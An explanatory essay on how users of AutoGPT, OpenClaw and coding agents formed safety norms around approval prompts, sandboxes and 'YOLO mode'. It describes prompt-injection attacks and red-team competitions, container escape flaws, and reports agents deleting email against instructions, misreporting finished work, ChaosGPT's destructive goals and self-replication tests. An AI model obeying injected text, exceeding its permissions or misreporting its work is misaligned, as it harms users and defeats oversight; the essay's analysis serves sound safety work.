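# How early adopters of open-source autonomous agents set safety norms, from AutoGPT to OpenClaw

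## What these agents can do, and who decides how safely they run

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no human input along the way. The model only produces text, and the program turns some of that text into actions, such as running a command, opening a file or sending a message. AutoGPT, which appeared in spring 2023, was one of the first open-source agents to draw a large following. OpenClaw, which began to spread in late 2025, is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

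The early adopters of AutoGPT and OpenClaw were people who installed these agents in the first months after release, usually by choice and on their own machines. Many had never run anything like them, and they learned much of what they knew about running agents safely from each other. It is hard to say whether those lessons prevented any harm without first knowing how an agent works and where it goes wrong.

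### The agent loop

Programmers argued for years about what the word "agent" meant. After crowdsourcing 211 definitions, Willison (2025) settled on this one in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function the program lets the model request, such as a mailbox search. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy an inbox, archive the newsletters and answer anyone who wants to move a meeting.

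1. The program gathers the request, its own standing instructions and a list of the available tools, and sends all of it to the model as text.
2. The model returns more text, in this case a request for a tool call: search the mailbox for unread messages.
3. The program checks that the request is well formed and that its settings permit the call, and then carries it out.
4. The program adds the result, perhaps two hundred subject lines, to the text and sends everything back to the model.
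5. The model requests the next call (open this message, archive those forty, send that reply), and the cycle repeats until it returns a final answer.

Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, runs on the same cycle, according to Anthropic's *Agent loop*. In OpenClaw, a process called the gateway connects the model to chat apps, tools and the user. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the stages in more detail, from receiving a message to saving the transcript, but in the same order.

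Only step 3 changes anything outside the conversation, so most precautions act there. Other people's words enter at step 4. The model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as parts of one text, and nothing guarantees that it will distinguish between them. Solomon Hykes, the creator of the container software Docker, more rudely defined an agent as a language model "wrecking its environment in a loop", a remark Willison (2025) recorded at a conference that June.

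### How useful access does damage

An agent asked to archive forty newsletters can archive the wrong messages even when no attacker is involved. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) calls this harmful misoperation. The user gives a vague instruction, the model guesses what it means, and the program acts on that guess with all the user's privileges. An agent that takes "old mail" to include tax receipts, for example, may delete them and report that the job is done, whereas a chatbot that misunderstands a request gives a poor answer. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks* recalls a real case in which OpenClaw deleted a Meta safety researcher's emails against instructions.

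Prompt injection does need an attacker. It is any text in an email, web page or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. A stranger might email the inbox's owner with a line telling the agent to forward the latest password-reset message to an outside address and then delete the copy. The agent has the tools to do this because it needs them to tidy and answer mail. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page, hostile text can still arrive in whatever the agent reads, even if only the owner can message it.

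How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5% rate matters because attackers can easily send many emails. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have roughly a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

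Newer models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

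A public test of OpenClaw was also encouraging. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes an open challenge to email an OpenClaw agent and make it reveal a file of secrets. The agent received more than 6,000 emails and never leaked the secret. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short written rule against revealing credentials and an instruction not to reply to emails, although it was able to. An agent whose job is to answer email gives attackers more opportunities. Users also choose their own models, and OpenClaw's developers warn that smaller and older ones remain much easier to manipulate. They cite published success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to a particular defence. Even a model that ignores every hostile email can misunderstand what its owner wants.

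Li and colleagues add two routes to harm. The first is a malicious skill. Skills are add-ons, often written by strangers, that tell an OpenClaw agent how to do a task, and a malicious one acts with whatever access the agent already has. The second is ordinary weak security, such as an exposed instance (an installation whose gateway can be reached from the public internet). Their paper classifies risks but doesn't measure how often each occurs. It explains that the risks compound because the agent takes in untrusted text, keeps going without supervision, accepts extensions and holds real privileges, all within one loop.

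### Ways to limit an agent

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. For the inbox, the agent could be allowed to read and archive messages but not delete or send them. But it then couldn't answer the people who want to move a meeting.

An approval prompt asks the user to allow a particular action before the agent takes it. Auto-approval lets the agent act without asking; AutoGPT called this "continuous mode", and later users say "YOLO mode", from "you only live once". OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* page describes options between these two. Allowlists name the commands that may run without a prompt. In "auto" mode, an automatic reviewer judges eligible commands outside the list and may allow them, refuse them or refer them to a human. These controls help little if the user clicks "allow" without reading, and an approved command can change any file within its reach.

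A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Two common forms are containers and virtual machines. A container shares the core of the host's operating system but has its own view of files and processes. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, so it uses more computing resources but is generally harder to break out of. Anthropic's comparison of sandboxes for Claude Code also includes lighter kinds, one of which confines only the commands the agent runs, not the rest of the program.

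When a user turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, the agent's tools run by default in a Docker container with no network connection, while the gateway stays outside. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* acknowledges that this is "not a perfect security boundary". The sandbox protects the files on the user's laptop, but once the user connects the agent to a mailbox, the mail is as much at risk as it would be without the sandbox.

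### Defaults, rules and what users tell each other

Developers make the first choice among these settings by picking the defaults, which are the settings a program has when the user changes nothing. Every new installation starts with them, including those of people who never open the manual. OpenClaw's *Security* claims that the program ships with "conservative defaults". On an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the same machine, and in most chat apps an unknown sender gets a pairing code instead of an answer.

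Those defaults govern who can talk to the agent, but the defaults for what it can do are far looser. On the machine that hosts the gateway, OpenClaw by default runs commands without checking them against an allowlist or asking for approval. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described this setting, called YOLO, as "the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly". Sandboxing is also off by default, according to the documentation shipped with version 2026.6.9. A stranger therefore cannot chat with a freshly installed agent, but once the owner connects a mailbox, the stranger's email goes to a model that can run commands without approval. Li and colleagues call such agents "insecure by default", and they are right about the settings for what an agent can do, while the developers are right about the settings for who can talk to it.

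Employers and governments can impose rules and penalize those who break them. A company can forbid staff to install an agent on a work laptop and discipline those who do, and a state can fine a business that leaks customers' data. But a company's rules cover only its own staff and equipment, and a hobbyist with a spare computer at home may never encounter either kind of rule.

That leaves the users, some of whom write hardening guides, which are step-by-step instructions for making an installation safer than its default. Others answer questions, as in the help thread *Prompt Injection via Telegram pipeline*, where the advice is to let a separate "reader" agent with few tools handle untrusted text and to keep a strict tool policy on the main agent. Developers also publish security advisories, which are notices of a flaw that usually include a severity rating and a fix, but users still have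 to hear about them and act on them.

### When advice becomes a norm

A safety norm is a rule of conduct that members of a community follow partly because they expect others to follow it and approve of it. Most advice does not meet this definition. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) gives a standard for telling the two apart in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society*. She holds that a rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to a given kind of situation, and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it. Some people must also believe that others might sanction them for breaking the rule, even if only through gossip or open censure.

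The preference is conditional, so one test for a norm is whether a person would act the same way if nobody else did. Someone who runs an agent in a container to protect family photographs would. That person is following advice, or what Bicchieri calls a prudential "ought", which says that anyone who wants a certain result should use the best means to it. Another user would happily skip the container, but expects other members to run one and to object when a newcomer posts a screenshot of an agent with full control of a work laptop. If that user runs a container because of this expectation, they are following a norm.

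Bicchieri also ties social norms to situations where self-interest conflicts with joint gain. Much of agent safety doesn't fit this description well, because the person who skips the precaution often bears the loss. It fits better when others bear the loss, such as correspondents whose private messages leak or users who install a skill that its publisher never checked. One would expect true norms to form more readily around those cases, and plain advice to dominate elsewhere.

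Norms among early adopters are hard to establish and hard to observe. According to Bicchieri, people form expectations about others' conduct by watching it over a long period. Users of a program released a few weeks ago have no such record and must rely on each other's posts. They also run their agents in private, and Bicchieri notes that when behaviour is private, public support for a norm can coexist with a good deal of deviance. Many forum posts recommending containers are therefore good evidence that members approve of using them, but weak evidence that members do so.

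### What must hold for a norm to reduce harm

Even a real norm may prevent nothing. Five things have to be true of it.

1. Someone states it, precisely enough to act on. "Be careful with permissions" hardly qualifies.
2. It reaches users, preferably before they connect their accounts.
3. They follow it, including when nobody can see.
4. It works, in the sense that the practice stops the harm in question. A container does little for a connected mailbox.
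5. They do not cancel the gain by granting the agent more access.

The rule's benefit can shrink quickly if the people who follow it then grant their agents more access. Let *r* be the share of users the rule reaches, *f* the share of those users who follow it, and *e* the share of followers' expected harm that it removes if they change nothing else. Let *k* be the factor by which the added access multiplies their risk. Total harm, as a fraction of harm without the rule, is 1 − *rf* + *rf*(1 − *e*)*k*.

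In a hypothetical example, the rule reaches half of users, half of those follow it, and it removes 80% of their risk. With no extra access (*k* = 1), total harm falls by only a fifth. If followers take on five times the risk, the gain disappears. The formula also assumes that followers started with as much at risk as everyone else. They probably had less at risk, since people who read hardening guides tend to be careful already, and that would make the real gain even smaller.

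The product's own options make the fifth condition easy to break. In *Safer than YOLO*, OpenClaw's developers keep YOLO mode available for environments that are "already externally sandboxed", so having a sandbox becomes a reason to turn off the prompts. A user can also mount folders from the host machine inside the sandbox, which the developers warn bypasses its file restrictions, or use "elevated" mode to run commands outside it. Each step has a sensible use. But someone might set up the sandbox, turn off the prompts because of it, and then mount a documents folder so that the agent can find an invoice. That person has followed the community's best-known advice and may be running more risk than a cautious user who never heard it.

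## 2023: AutoGPT, continuous mode and the first advice to use a container

### How AutoGPT spread

Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of a company called Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT (then spelled Auto-GPT) to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Anyone with a paid OpenAI account could give the program a goal and leave the model to work out the steps, although users without access to GPT-4 had to use the older GPT-3.5. *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023) described people using AutoGPT to research products and prepare for podcasts, and versions of it to write and debug software.

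GitHub users can "star" a project, which is much like bookmarking it. AutoGPT had 2,104 stars on 2 April, 1,509 of them new that day, according to *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023), an issue of Changelog Nightly, a daily email about fast-growing projects. The next day it was the top trending project on GitHub, and on 12 April it trended on Twitter with more than 6,600 tweets, according to the internet-culture site Know Your Meme. Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023) lists 67,717 stars by 15 April, about 32 times the 2 April figure. Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* shows that it was still among GitHub's 40 most-starred projects in November 2026.

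| Date | AutoGPT | AgentGPT | BabyAGI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2023 | 2,104 | – | – | Changelog Nightly |
| 9 April 2023 | 19,394 | – | – | Changelog Nightly |
| 11 April 2023 | 26,544 | – | – | Changelog Nightly |
| 12 April 2023 | 35,559 | – | – | Changelog Nightly |
| 15 April 2023 | 67,717 | 11,572 | 9,277 | Tech Garden |
| 1 May 2023 | – | 20,242 | 12,854 | Tech Garden |
| 1 November 2026 | 187,900 | – | – | Star History |

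These figures measure attention. Many people star a project without installing it, so we can't infer from the counts how many people ran AutoGPT, let alone how they ran it.

BabyAGI and AgentGPT appeared within days. The venture capital firm Decibel dates BabyAGI's repository to 3 April and AgentGPT's to 7 April. Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle, wrote BabyAGI after noticing people use ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and wondering whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. His first version only produced text and did not carry out its own plans. In less than two weeks, other developers, including the team behind the programming toolkit LangChain, had built versions that acted on the internet. Nakajima was new to GitHub and was surprised that anyone was running his code. AgentGPT ran in the browser, so people could try an agent without installing anything.

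### Approval prompts and continuous mode

By default, AutoGPT proposed an action and waited for the user to reply. The README (the introductory page of a GitHub project) in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* listed the possible replies. Typing "y" approved one command, "y -N" approved the next N commands, and "n" closed the program. The user could also type feedback for the agent. The "y -N" option was a limited form of auto-approval. For example, a user willing to let the agent run ten web searches could enter "y -10", and the prompts would return afterwards.

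These prompts mattered a great deal because of the tools AutoGPT could use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey with a case study of AutoGPT from version 0.4.3 onwards, lists tools for searching the web, reading pages, changing files, running Python code and running any shell command.

Continuous mode removed the prompts altogether. Users turned it on by adding `--continuous` to the command that started the program. The developers put a skull and a warning sign in the heading of its README section. They called the mode "NOT recommended" and "potentially dangerous", warned that the agent might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize", and ended with "Use at your own risk."

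Despite the blunt warning, continuous mode was a large part of the appeal. Cheung (2023) wrote in *How AI would destroy humanity*, a newsletter issue of 10 April, that AutoGPT's recent virality "mostly surrounds" this feature. That is one writer's impression, but it is plausible, because people wanted to watch GPT-4 work by itself, and an agent that stops for permission at every step doesn't quite do that.

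The prompts also let users notice when the agent was getting nowhere, which happened often. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (June 2023) describes how AutoGPT could get stuck in a loop without detecting it. The paper notes that having a human authorize each step may reduce the risks, and that continuous mode skips this check. It proposes a "supervisor" agent to detect loops and another agent to judge whether a sensitive task is malicious. The second idea resembles the automatic reviewer that OpenClaw now offers.

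A loop cost money because every step meant another paid request to OpenAI. GPT-4 then cost at least $0.03 per thousand tokens (about 750 words) of input and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output. An agent that sent 6,000 tokens and received 500 at each step would have spent 21 cents a step, or $21 per hundred steps, even if it achieved nothing. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental charges were the most immediate risk from these agents. Nakajima told Kahn that he communicated the risk clearly and urged others to do the same. His remark about charges was about as close as anyone came that spring to proposing a norm for other developers.

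### Where users learned to run it

Most of the official advice was in the README. The Docker instructions came fairly early, but the warning about continuous mode was much further down. Below that, a passage on running the agent with only GPT-3.5 ended with a recommendation to use a virtual machine "for tasks that require high security measures". The developers didn't explain which tasks those were, so a newcomer who wanted the agent to sort a folder of documents could easily have decided that the advice didn't apply to them.

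The developers also told users to set spending limits with OpenAI. Significant Gravitas added a warning to the README that spring telling users to review the code of any plugin, since a plugin could run any Python code and steal their API keys (the secret codes that let a program charge a user's account). The program also displayed a warning before it loaded any plugin that was not on the user's allowlist. A long disclaimer made users "solely responsible" for anything they did based on the program's output.

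Later in 2023, Significant Gravitas shortened the README and moved the setup instructions and the continuous-mode warning to a separate documentation site. The disclaimer stayed in the README. AutoGPT's later documentation still has the warning in the same words.

The trouble was that the spring README explained how to start AutoGPT in Docker, then gave `--continuous` as an example of an extra argument users could add, with no warning next to it. Similarly, a 2023 build of the documentation's setup page has the Docker instructions and the continuous-mode command a few lines apart, but the warning is on a separate page, *Usage*.

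Tutorial writers then copied the commands, including some who cared about safety. Finxter's *Setting Up Auto-GPT Any Other Way is Dangerous!* criticizes most online guides, including Finxter's own earlier one, for not recommending Docker, and it tells readers to monitor their costs and set limits. A few steps later, it gives the continuous-mode command as an optional extra. A similar tutorial from the technical publisher Packt praises Docker as a "convenient and secure solution" and offers the same command in nearly the same words as the official page. Neither tutorial explains at that point what the command does.

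AutoGPT also displayed its warning on screen when continuous mode started, but readers of these tutorials saw it after a guide had called their setup the safe one. Some probably concluded that the container made continuous mode acceptable, which was reasonable as far as the files on their computer were concerned. But a container doesn't prevent a runaway bill, and it can't keep the OpenAI key from the agent, which needs the key to work. Two tutorials are too few to establish how common this pairing was, but they show how readers could follow safety advice exactly and end up with a container and no approval prompts.

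One of AutoGPT's defaults probably did more for safety than any of these paragraphs. In the same 2023 documentation, the developers explain that, for security reasons, Python execution is off by default when AutoGPT runs without Docker. Even people who ran the main program outside a container needed Docker if they wanted the agent to run scripts. This default applied even to users who had never opened a tutorial. The developers also let users turn off whole groups of commands, such as those for running code, which is a simple form of least privilege, but this only helped people who knew about the option.

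The README sent users with questions to a Q&A page and to Discord, a group-chat service. Web searches rarely turn up Discord conversations, so the advice that is still easy to find is mostly in guides, books and GitHub issues (public threads where users report problems). In *Unlocking the Power of Auto-GPT and Its Plugins*, Cugunov (2024) mentions an issue he had reported, number 666, in which he says that his agent "managed to break out of its own boundaries" through an exploit it found by itself. He gives this as a reason to use Docker. It would be remarkable for an agent of that period, and the evidence for it is his own account.

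Cugunov also gives some of the most practical advice on continuous mode. He suggests keeping confirmation prompts for commands that cost money or can't be undone, listing which actions the agent may and may not take, and starting with low spending limits, then raising them as the user sees how the agent behaves. An agent that handles email, for instance, should ask before it sends anything. In a passage on his favourite uses, Packt's *Known use cases of continuous mode*, he writes that he prefers AutoGPT to run continuously and ask only when it needs input.

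Almost all of this was prudential advice in Bicchieri's sense. The Finxter guide warns readers that they ignore the Docker recommendation at their own peril, and the developers hold the user responsible for every loss. None of these guides suggests that other users would think less of someone who skipped the container.

### ChaosGPT

The best-known run of continuous mode was a stunt that an anonymous YouTuber posted on 5 April 2023, less than a week after AutoGPT's release. The video showed ChaosGPT, a modified copy of AutoGPT whose goals included destroying humanity, world domination and immortality. The Decoder reported that it ran on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, and could browse the web, save files, run code and consult other GPT agents.

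The video opens with the words "Continuous mode: Enabled" and the developers' warning, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023). Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT* adds that the program asked for a yes or no before continuing and the user typed "y".

ChaosGPT then searched Google for nuclear weapons and saved notes on what it found, which brought it no closer to a weapon than anyone could get with a search engine. It also had a Twitter account. The project's main achievement was publicity. Know Your Meme put the video at more than 119,000 views in its first week.

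The stunt revealed little about what a malicious agent could do, since the model was weak and the goal absurd. It may have affected how people saw the warning, because viewers watched somebody dismiss it with one keystroke, for an agent with the worst goal its owner could think of, and saw nothing terrible happen.

### The containers had flaws too

On 13 July 2023, three and a half months after AutoGPT's release, two security advisories showed that some users who had followed the advice to run it in Docker had not protected their computers. Each advisory has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly reported software flaw. The developers fixed both flaws in version 0.4.3.

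CVE-2023-37273 was a flaw that affected people who ran the whole program in a container. The repository included a Docker configuration that let code inside the container change files that should have been out of its reach. Malicious code could use this to take control of the host computer later. According to Auto-GPT's advisory, this configuration differed from the one in the official Docker instructions. OSV's *CVE-2023-37273* (2023), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, rates the flaw 8.1 out of 10, or "high", and lists releases back to 0.1.0 as affected.

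Whether "use Docker" protected someone therefore depended on which file they used. Readers of Finxter and Packt created a file by hand that was much like the official one, and should have avoided this flaw. People who copied the repository and started Docker from there, which were much the same steps the spring README had given, got the unsafe file. They had followed the advice as they understood it, and nothing on their screens would have shown them the difference.

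CVE-2023-37274 affected people who ran AutoGPT directly on their computers. The program was supposed to run the agent's Python code in a temporary container with access to one workspace folder. According to OSV's *CVE-2023-37274* (2023), the program did not check where it saved that code, so it could save malicious code outside the workspace, where it might later run on the host. The flaw's severity score was 7.5, also "high". A command added in version 0.4.1 introduced the flaw, so it existed for a much shorter time. For anyone who could not update, Auto-GPT's advisory suggested a virtual machine, or another environment where damage to files would not matter much. The README had recommended virtual machines for high-security tasks since the spring.

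A third advisory from the same day, OSV's *CVE-2023-37275* (2023), describes a flaw that let a malicious web page put misleading messages on the screen where users decided what to approve, and rates it as "low".

Using a container was still reasonable advice despite these flaws. CVE-2023-37273 mattered only if malicious code was already running inside the container, and without a container that code could have reached the user's files from the start. CVE-2023-37274 could, at worst, let the agent's code run directly on the computer, as it would have without a container. But tutorial writers had recommended Docker as something a person either used or didn't, when how much a container protects depends on what its owner shares with it.

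After reading the advisory for CVE-2023-37273, one user told the developers in GitHub issue 7114 that AutoGPT's Docker configuration still shared the entire project folder with the container. The advisory's patch had made two sensitive files read-only and left the rest of the folder as it was. The user argued that the developers should share only what needed saving, such as the data and logs folders. GitHub numbers issues in order, and AutoGPT's *Issues* dates number 7177 to 30 May 2024, so issue 7114 came earlier, probably that spring.

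The request for least privilege was sound, and the developers had already met it in their 2023 setup instructions, where the Docker file shared only three folders, for the workspace, data and logs. Further down the same page, however, they offered plainer Docker commands for those who "dare", and these shared the whole folder. The user found the inconsistency by reading the file. Most people who install a program in a container never do that, and a norm of simply using a container gives them no reason to start.

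### Why so little seems to have gone wrong

Nobody appears to have counted the accidents AutoGPT caused. The vulnerability records contain no sign of attacks. GCVE's *CVE-2023-37273* lists exploitation as "none", and Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2023-37274* gives an exploit-prediction score of 0.003, which means an estimated 0.3% chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. But these databases cover attacks, so they would not include a user whose agent deleted a folder of photographs in April 2023. Still, so many people were watching AutoGPT that a disaster would probably have become famous, and the most famous episode was ChaosGPT.

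Caution is a weak explanation for this. The feature that drew people in switched off the prompts, and even users careful enough to choose Docker sometimes got a container with a security flaw. ChaosGPT's owner took no visible precautions, yet with the prompts off and a hostile goal, it produced only searches, notes and publicity. A single run on GPT-3.5 can't settle the matter, but the result is what one would expect if the agent's own limits were the main thing preventing harm.

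Tests of a later model point the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports on tasks that a model would need to complete in order to copy itself and acquire resources, such as using a cloud account to set up another language model. GPT-4o completed some of the substeps but scored 0% over 100 trials. It also failed all ten attempts at a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and it solved 19% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test built from real software bugs, on the first try. OpenAI concluded that it could not "robustly take autonomous actions". AutoGPT's first users had older models than this and cruder software around them. An agent that lost track of its own task after a few dozen steps was in no position to run a fraud or a cyberattack from beginning to end, whatever its owner had approved. (Agents have since become far more capable, so these results are of historical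 interest only.)

But an agent's incompetence protects people only from harms that take many correct steps. Deleting the wrong folder takes one command, which GPT-4 could easily write, and a confused agent may even be more likely to issue it. AutoGPT's limited access probably did more to prevent harm. Its standard tools searched the web, handled files and ran code, and none of the tools listed in the 2026 survey opened a mailbox or a chat account. Much of what people asked it to do was research, where a mistake meant a bad report. The approval prompts must also have stopped some bad commands, at least among users who kept them on and read them. The bills gave everyone a reason to watch the agent or stop it early.

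The agents' limited competence best explains why there were no large, complicated harms in 2023, but it only partly explains why small ones seem to have been rare. There is little evidence that advice from other users did much to prevent either. People who ignored the warnings mostly lost some time and a few dollars, so users had little reason to become more cautious. The models kept improving, and the coding agents that came next also let users skip approval.

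## Late 2023 to 2025: coding agents make skipping approval a normal option

Users could give AutoGPT any goal, but it rarely succeeded. Most of the popular open-source agents that followed had the narrower job of writing and running code. Open Interpreter, which became popular in September 2023, ran code on the user's computer in response to chat messages. OpenDevin began in March 2024 as an open-source alternative to Devin, a commercial "AI software engineer", and later became OpenHands. Cline, an extension for the code editor VS Code, followed that summer.

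In 2025 the large AI companies released their own terminal coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code in February, OpenAI's Codex CLI in April and Google's Gemini CLI in June. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are open source. Claude Code is not, but hobbyists copied a lot from it, including its vocabulary.

Programming suits agents because they can check their own work. *Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) describes coding agents as brute-force tools that try solutions until one works. Given a failing test, an agent edits the code, runs the test, reads the error and tries again. AutoGPT often got stuck in loops without detecting it, but a good set of tests clearly shows a coding agent whether it has finished.

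This also made approval prompts much more annoying. An agent that needs twenty attempts, with one edit and one command in each, would ask for permission forty times, and the user would have to stay at the desk to give it. Willison calls this "kind of tedious" but considers the loss of effectiveness the bigger problem, since brute force works only if the agent can make many attempts. AutoGPT's continuous mode had mostly let an agent that achieved little run for longer, but by 2025 skipping approval could give users finished software.

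### What the programs did by default

The early open-source projects either asked the user for approval or isolated the agent. Open Interpreter asked before it ran any code, unless the user started it with the option `-y`. Its developers relied on the user to read the code. Cline asked before it changed a file or ran a command, and let users auto-approve some kinds of action. OpenHands ran the agent's commands in a Docker container and, by default, did not ask. Its developers relied on the container to limit the damage.

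The companies combined these approaches in different ways. Anthropic's guide to good practice, *Claude Code*, which was online by September 2025, says the program asks before any action that might modify the system, a default the company calls "deliberately conservative". According to a revision of Codex's documentation, *README / docs refactor (#2724)* (2025), Codex could only read files until the user marked a folder as trusted. It could then edit files and run commands in that folder without asking, but it worked inside a sandbox and asked when it needed to leave. Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* lists a sandbox that is off by default, and Google's *Core concepts* says the agent asks before writing files or running shell commands.

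| Program and date of documents | Default | Option that skips prompts | Warning | Sandbox | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, online by September 2025 | Asks before changes | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Risk of data loss, system corruption and data theft | Example container to set up; built-in sandbox added October 2025 | Anthropic; Willison |
| Codex CLI, October 2025 | Read-only, then free to act inside a trusted folder | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` | "Not recommended" | On by default; this option removes it | *README / docs refactor (#2724)* |
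| Gemini CLI, undated, probably 2025 | Asks before changes | `--yolo` | "High risk, high speed" | Off by default; on with `--yolo` | Google |

The `--yolo` option turned the sandbox on in Gemini CLI, according to Google's documentation, but turned it off in Codex. Many people used the two programs side by side. Someone who learned the option in one and typed it in the other would still skip the approval prompts, but at a very different level of risk.

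Turning on a sandbox gave only partial protection. On a Mac, Gemini CLI's default sandbox profile let the agent write only to the project folder and a few others, but allowed other operations. The agent couldn't overwrite the owner's photographs in other folders, but it could presumably read a file of passwords and send the contents elsewhere.

Codex let users turn off approval prompts and keep the sandbox. Its first release, in April 2025, had a "Full Auto" mode that ran commands without asking, inside a sandbox with no network connection. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, which describes Codex as of 2026, still treats approvals and the sandbox as separate settings, so a user can set approvals to "never" and remain sandboxed.

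But some users wanted neither approval prompts nor a sandbox. In June 2025, *feat: add --dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox* (Bolin, 2025) responded to a user's issue by adding a single option that removed both. This option has legitimate uses. For example, OpenAI notes that its Linux sandbox may fail inside a Docker container, in which case users have to turn the sandbox off and rely on the container for protection.

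### "YOLO mode" and the frightening names

"YOLO mode" is an informal name for letting a coding agent skip permissions. It comes from "you only live once", which people say before doing something foolish, and the joke depended on everyone knowing that the mode was a bad idea. Docker's *YOLO Mode* traces the term to Cursor, a commercial code editor, and then to Claude Code, but cites no source. By October 2025, the settings table in Codex's documentation had a row headed "YOLO (not recommended)". Google's official glossary includes the term but says it stands for "You Only Look Once", which is actually the name of a family of image-recognition models. A guide to Claude Code from the Gnosis Research Center, a university computing group, uses the name and lists the mode's pros and cons like those of any other feature.

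The spread of a word is weak evidence about what people did, since they can name a setting without using it. It does show that people had come to discuss skipping approval openly, using a short name that worked across products, whereas AutoGPT's developers had marked their setting for it with a skull.

The long names, however, served as warnings. In the help text for the new Codex option, Bolin called it "EXTREMELY DANGEROUS" and intended the option only for environments with some other sandbox around them. In *Living dangerously with Claude*, a talk to Claude Code enthusiasts that October, Willison (2025) also said that the Claude Code option has its scary name for a reason.

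The flag name `--dangerously-skip-permissions` contains its own warning, which fixed a weakness in AutoGPT's design. The warning for AutoGPT's `--continuous` was on a separate page, and tutorial writers copied the command without it. Anyone who copies the newer flag also copies the word "dangerously", and users see that word each time they type the flag, even long after they have forgotten the documentation.

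The name warns of danger but doesn't tell users to run the agent in a container, which is the condition that makes the option reasonable. OpenAI then gave its option the alias `--yolo`, which is quicker to type and contains no warning. According to Google's *Gemini CLI settings*, users can turn on YOLO mode only from the command line and can't save it as their default approval mode. They therefore have to choose it again for each session, although anyone who can write a shell shortcut can quickly get around that.

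Cursor let users skip approval through a setting called "auto-run", which they could switch on once and leave on. In the Hacker News discussion of Willison's talk, *Living Dangerously with Claude* (2025), one commenter wrote that anyone from the Cursor world "already YOLO's it by default". That is one person's impression, but one would expect a saved setting to have this effect.

Willison built the talk around two contradictory slides, one with the advice always to skip permissions and the other with the advice never to. The audience cheered only the first. Enthusiasts at a meetup were responding to a joke, so their reaction is weak evidence of what users in general thought. But on Bicchieri's account, people infer norms from what others visibly approve of, and a newcomer in that room would have learned that experienced users admired the risky choice.

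### Most of them knew

A survey in *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that people didn't turn the prompts off out of ignorance. Of the 64 surveyed users of AI coding editors who used auto-approval at least sometimes, 49 (77%) understood the risks. Of those 49, 44 would or might keep using it, often because it was efficient and convenient.

The figures are rough. The paper combines "Yes" and "Maybe" answers, so the number who had firmly decided to continue could be well below 44. It reports 124 participants in the main text but 112 in the appendix, which would put auto-approval users at either 52% or 57% of the sample. The researchers recruited through professional networks and public forums, so their sample may well differ from coding-agent users in general.

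The gap that Liu and colleagues see in this result between awareness and practice may be smaller than it looks. They asked how often people used auto-approval, for which tasks, and whether they understood the risk, but they report no question about sandboxes. A developer who auto-approved everything inside a disposable container with nothing valuable in it would be acting sensibly, but would appear in their results as someone who knew the danger and ignored it.

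Either way, another warning would probably have had little effect on these users, most of whom already accepted its message. Going back to approving every command conflicted with their main reason for using the software, so they were more likely to follow advice about where to run the agent.

### Skip the prompts, but only in a sandbox

Willison set out such advice in September 2025. Besides bad commands and stolen data, he warned that an attacker could use an unattended agent's machine as a base for attacking others. He then gave three ways to use YOLO mode anyway:

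1. Run the agent in a sandbox that restricts its files, secrets and network connections.
2. Run it on someone else's computer, such as a rented cloud environment.
3. Take the risk, try to keep malicious text away from it, and hope to catch mistakes in time.

"Most people choose option 3," he added. He had no figures for this, but he spends a lot of time among these users and had no obvious reason to flatter them.

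He preferred the second option and used GitHub Codespaces, which provides a container on one of Microsoft's machines and opens in the browser. If the agent goes wrong there, it wastes Microsoft's processor time, and the worst outcomes are that an attacker copies the code or that bad code reaches the attached repository. He also thought running Docker on one's own computer was reasonable for most people, even though attackers sometimes find ways out of containers.

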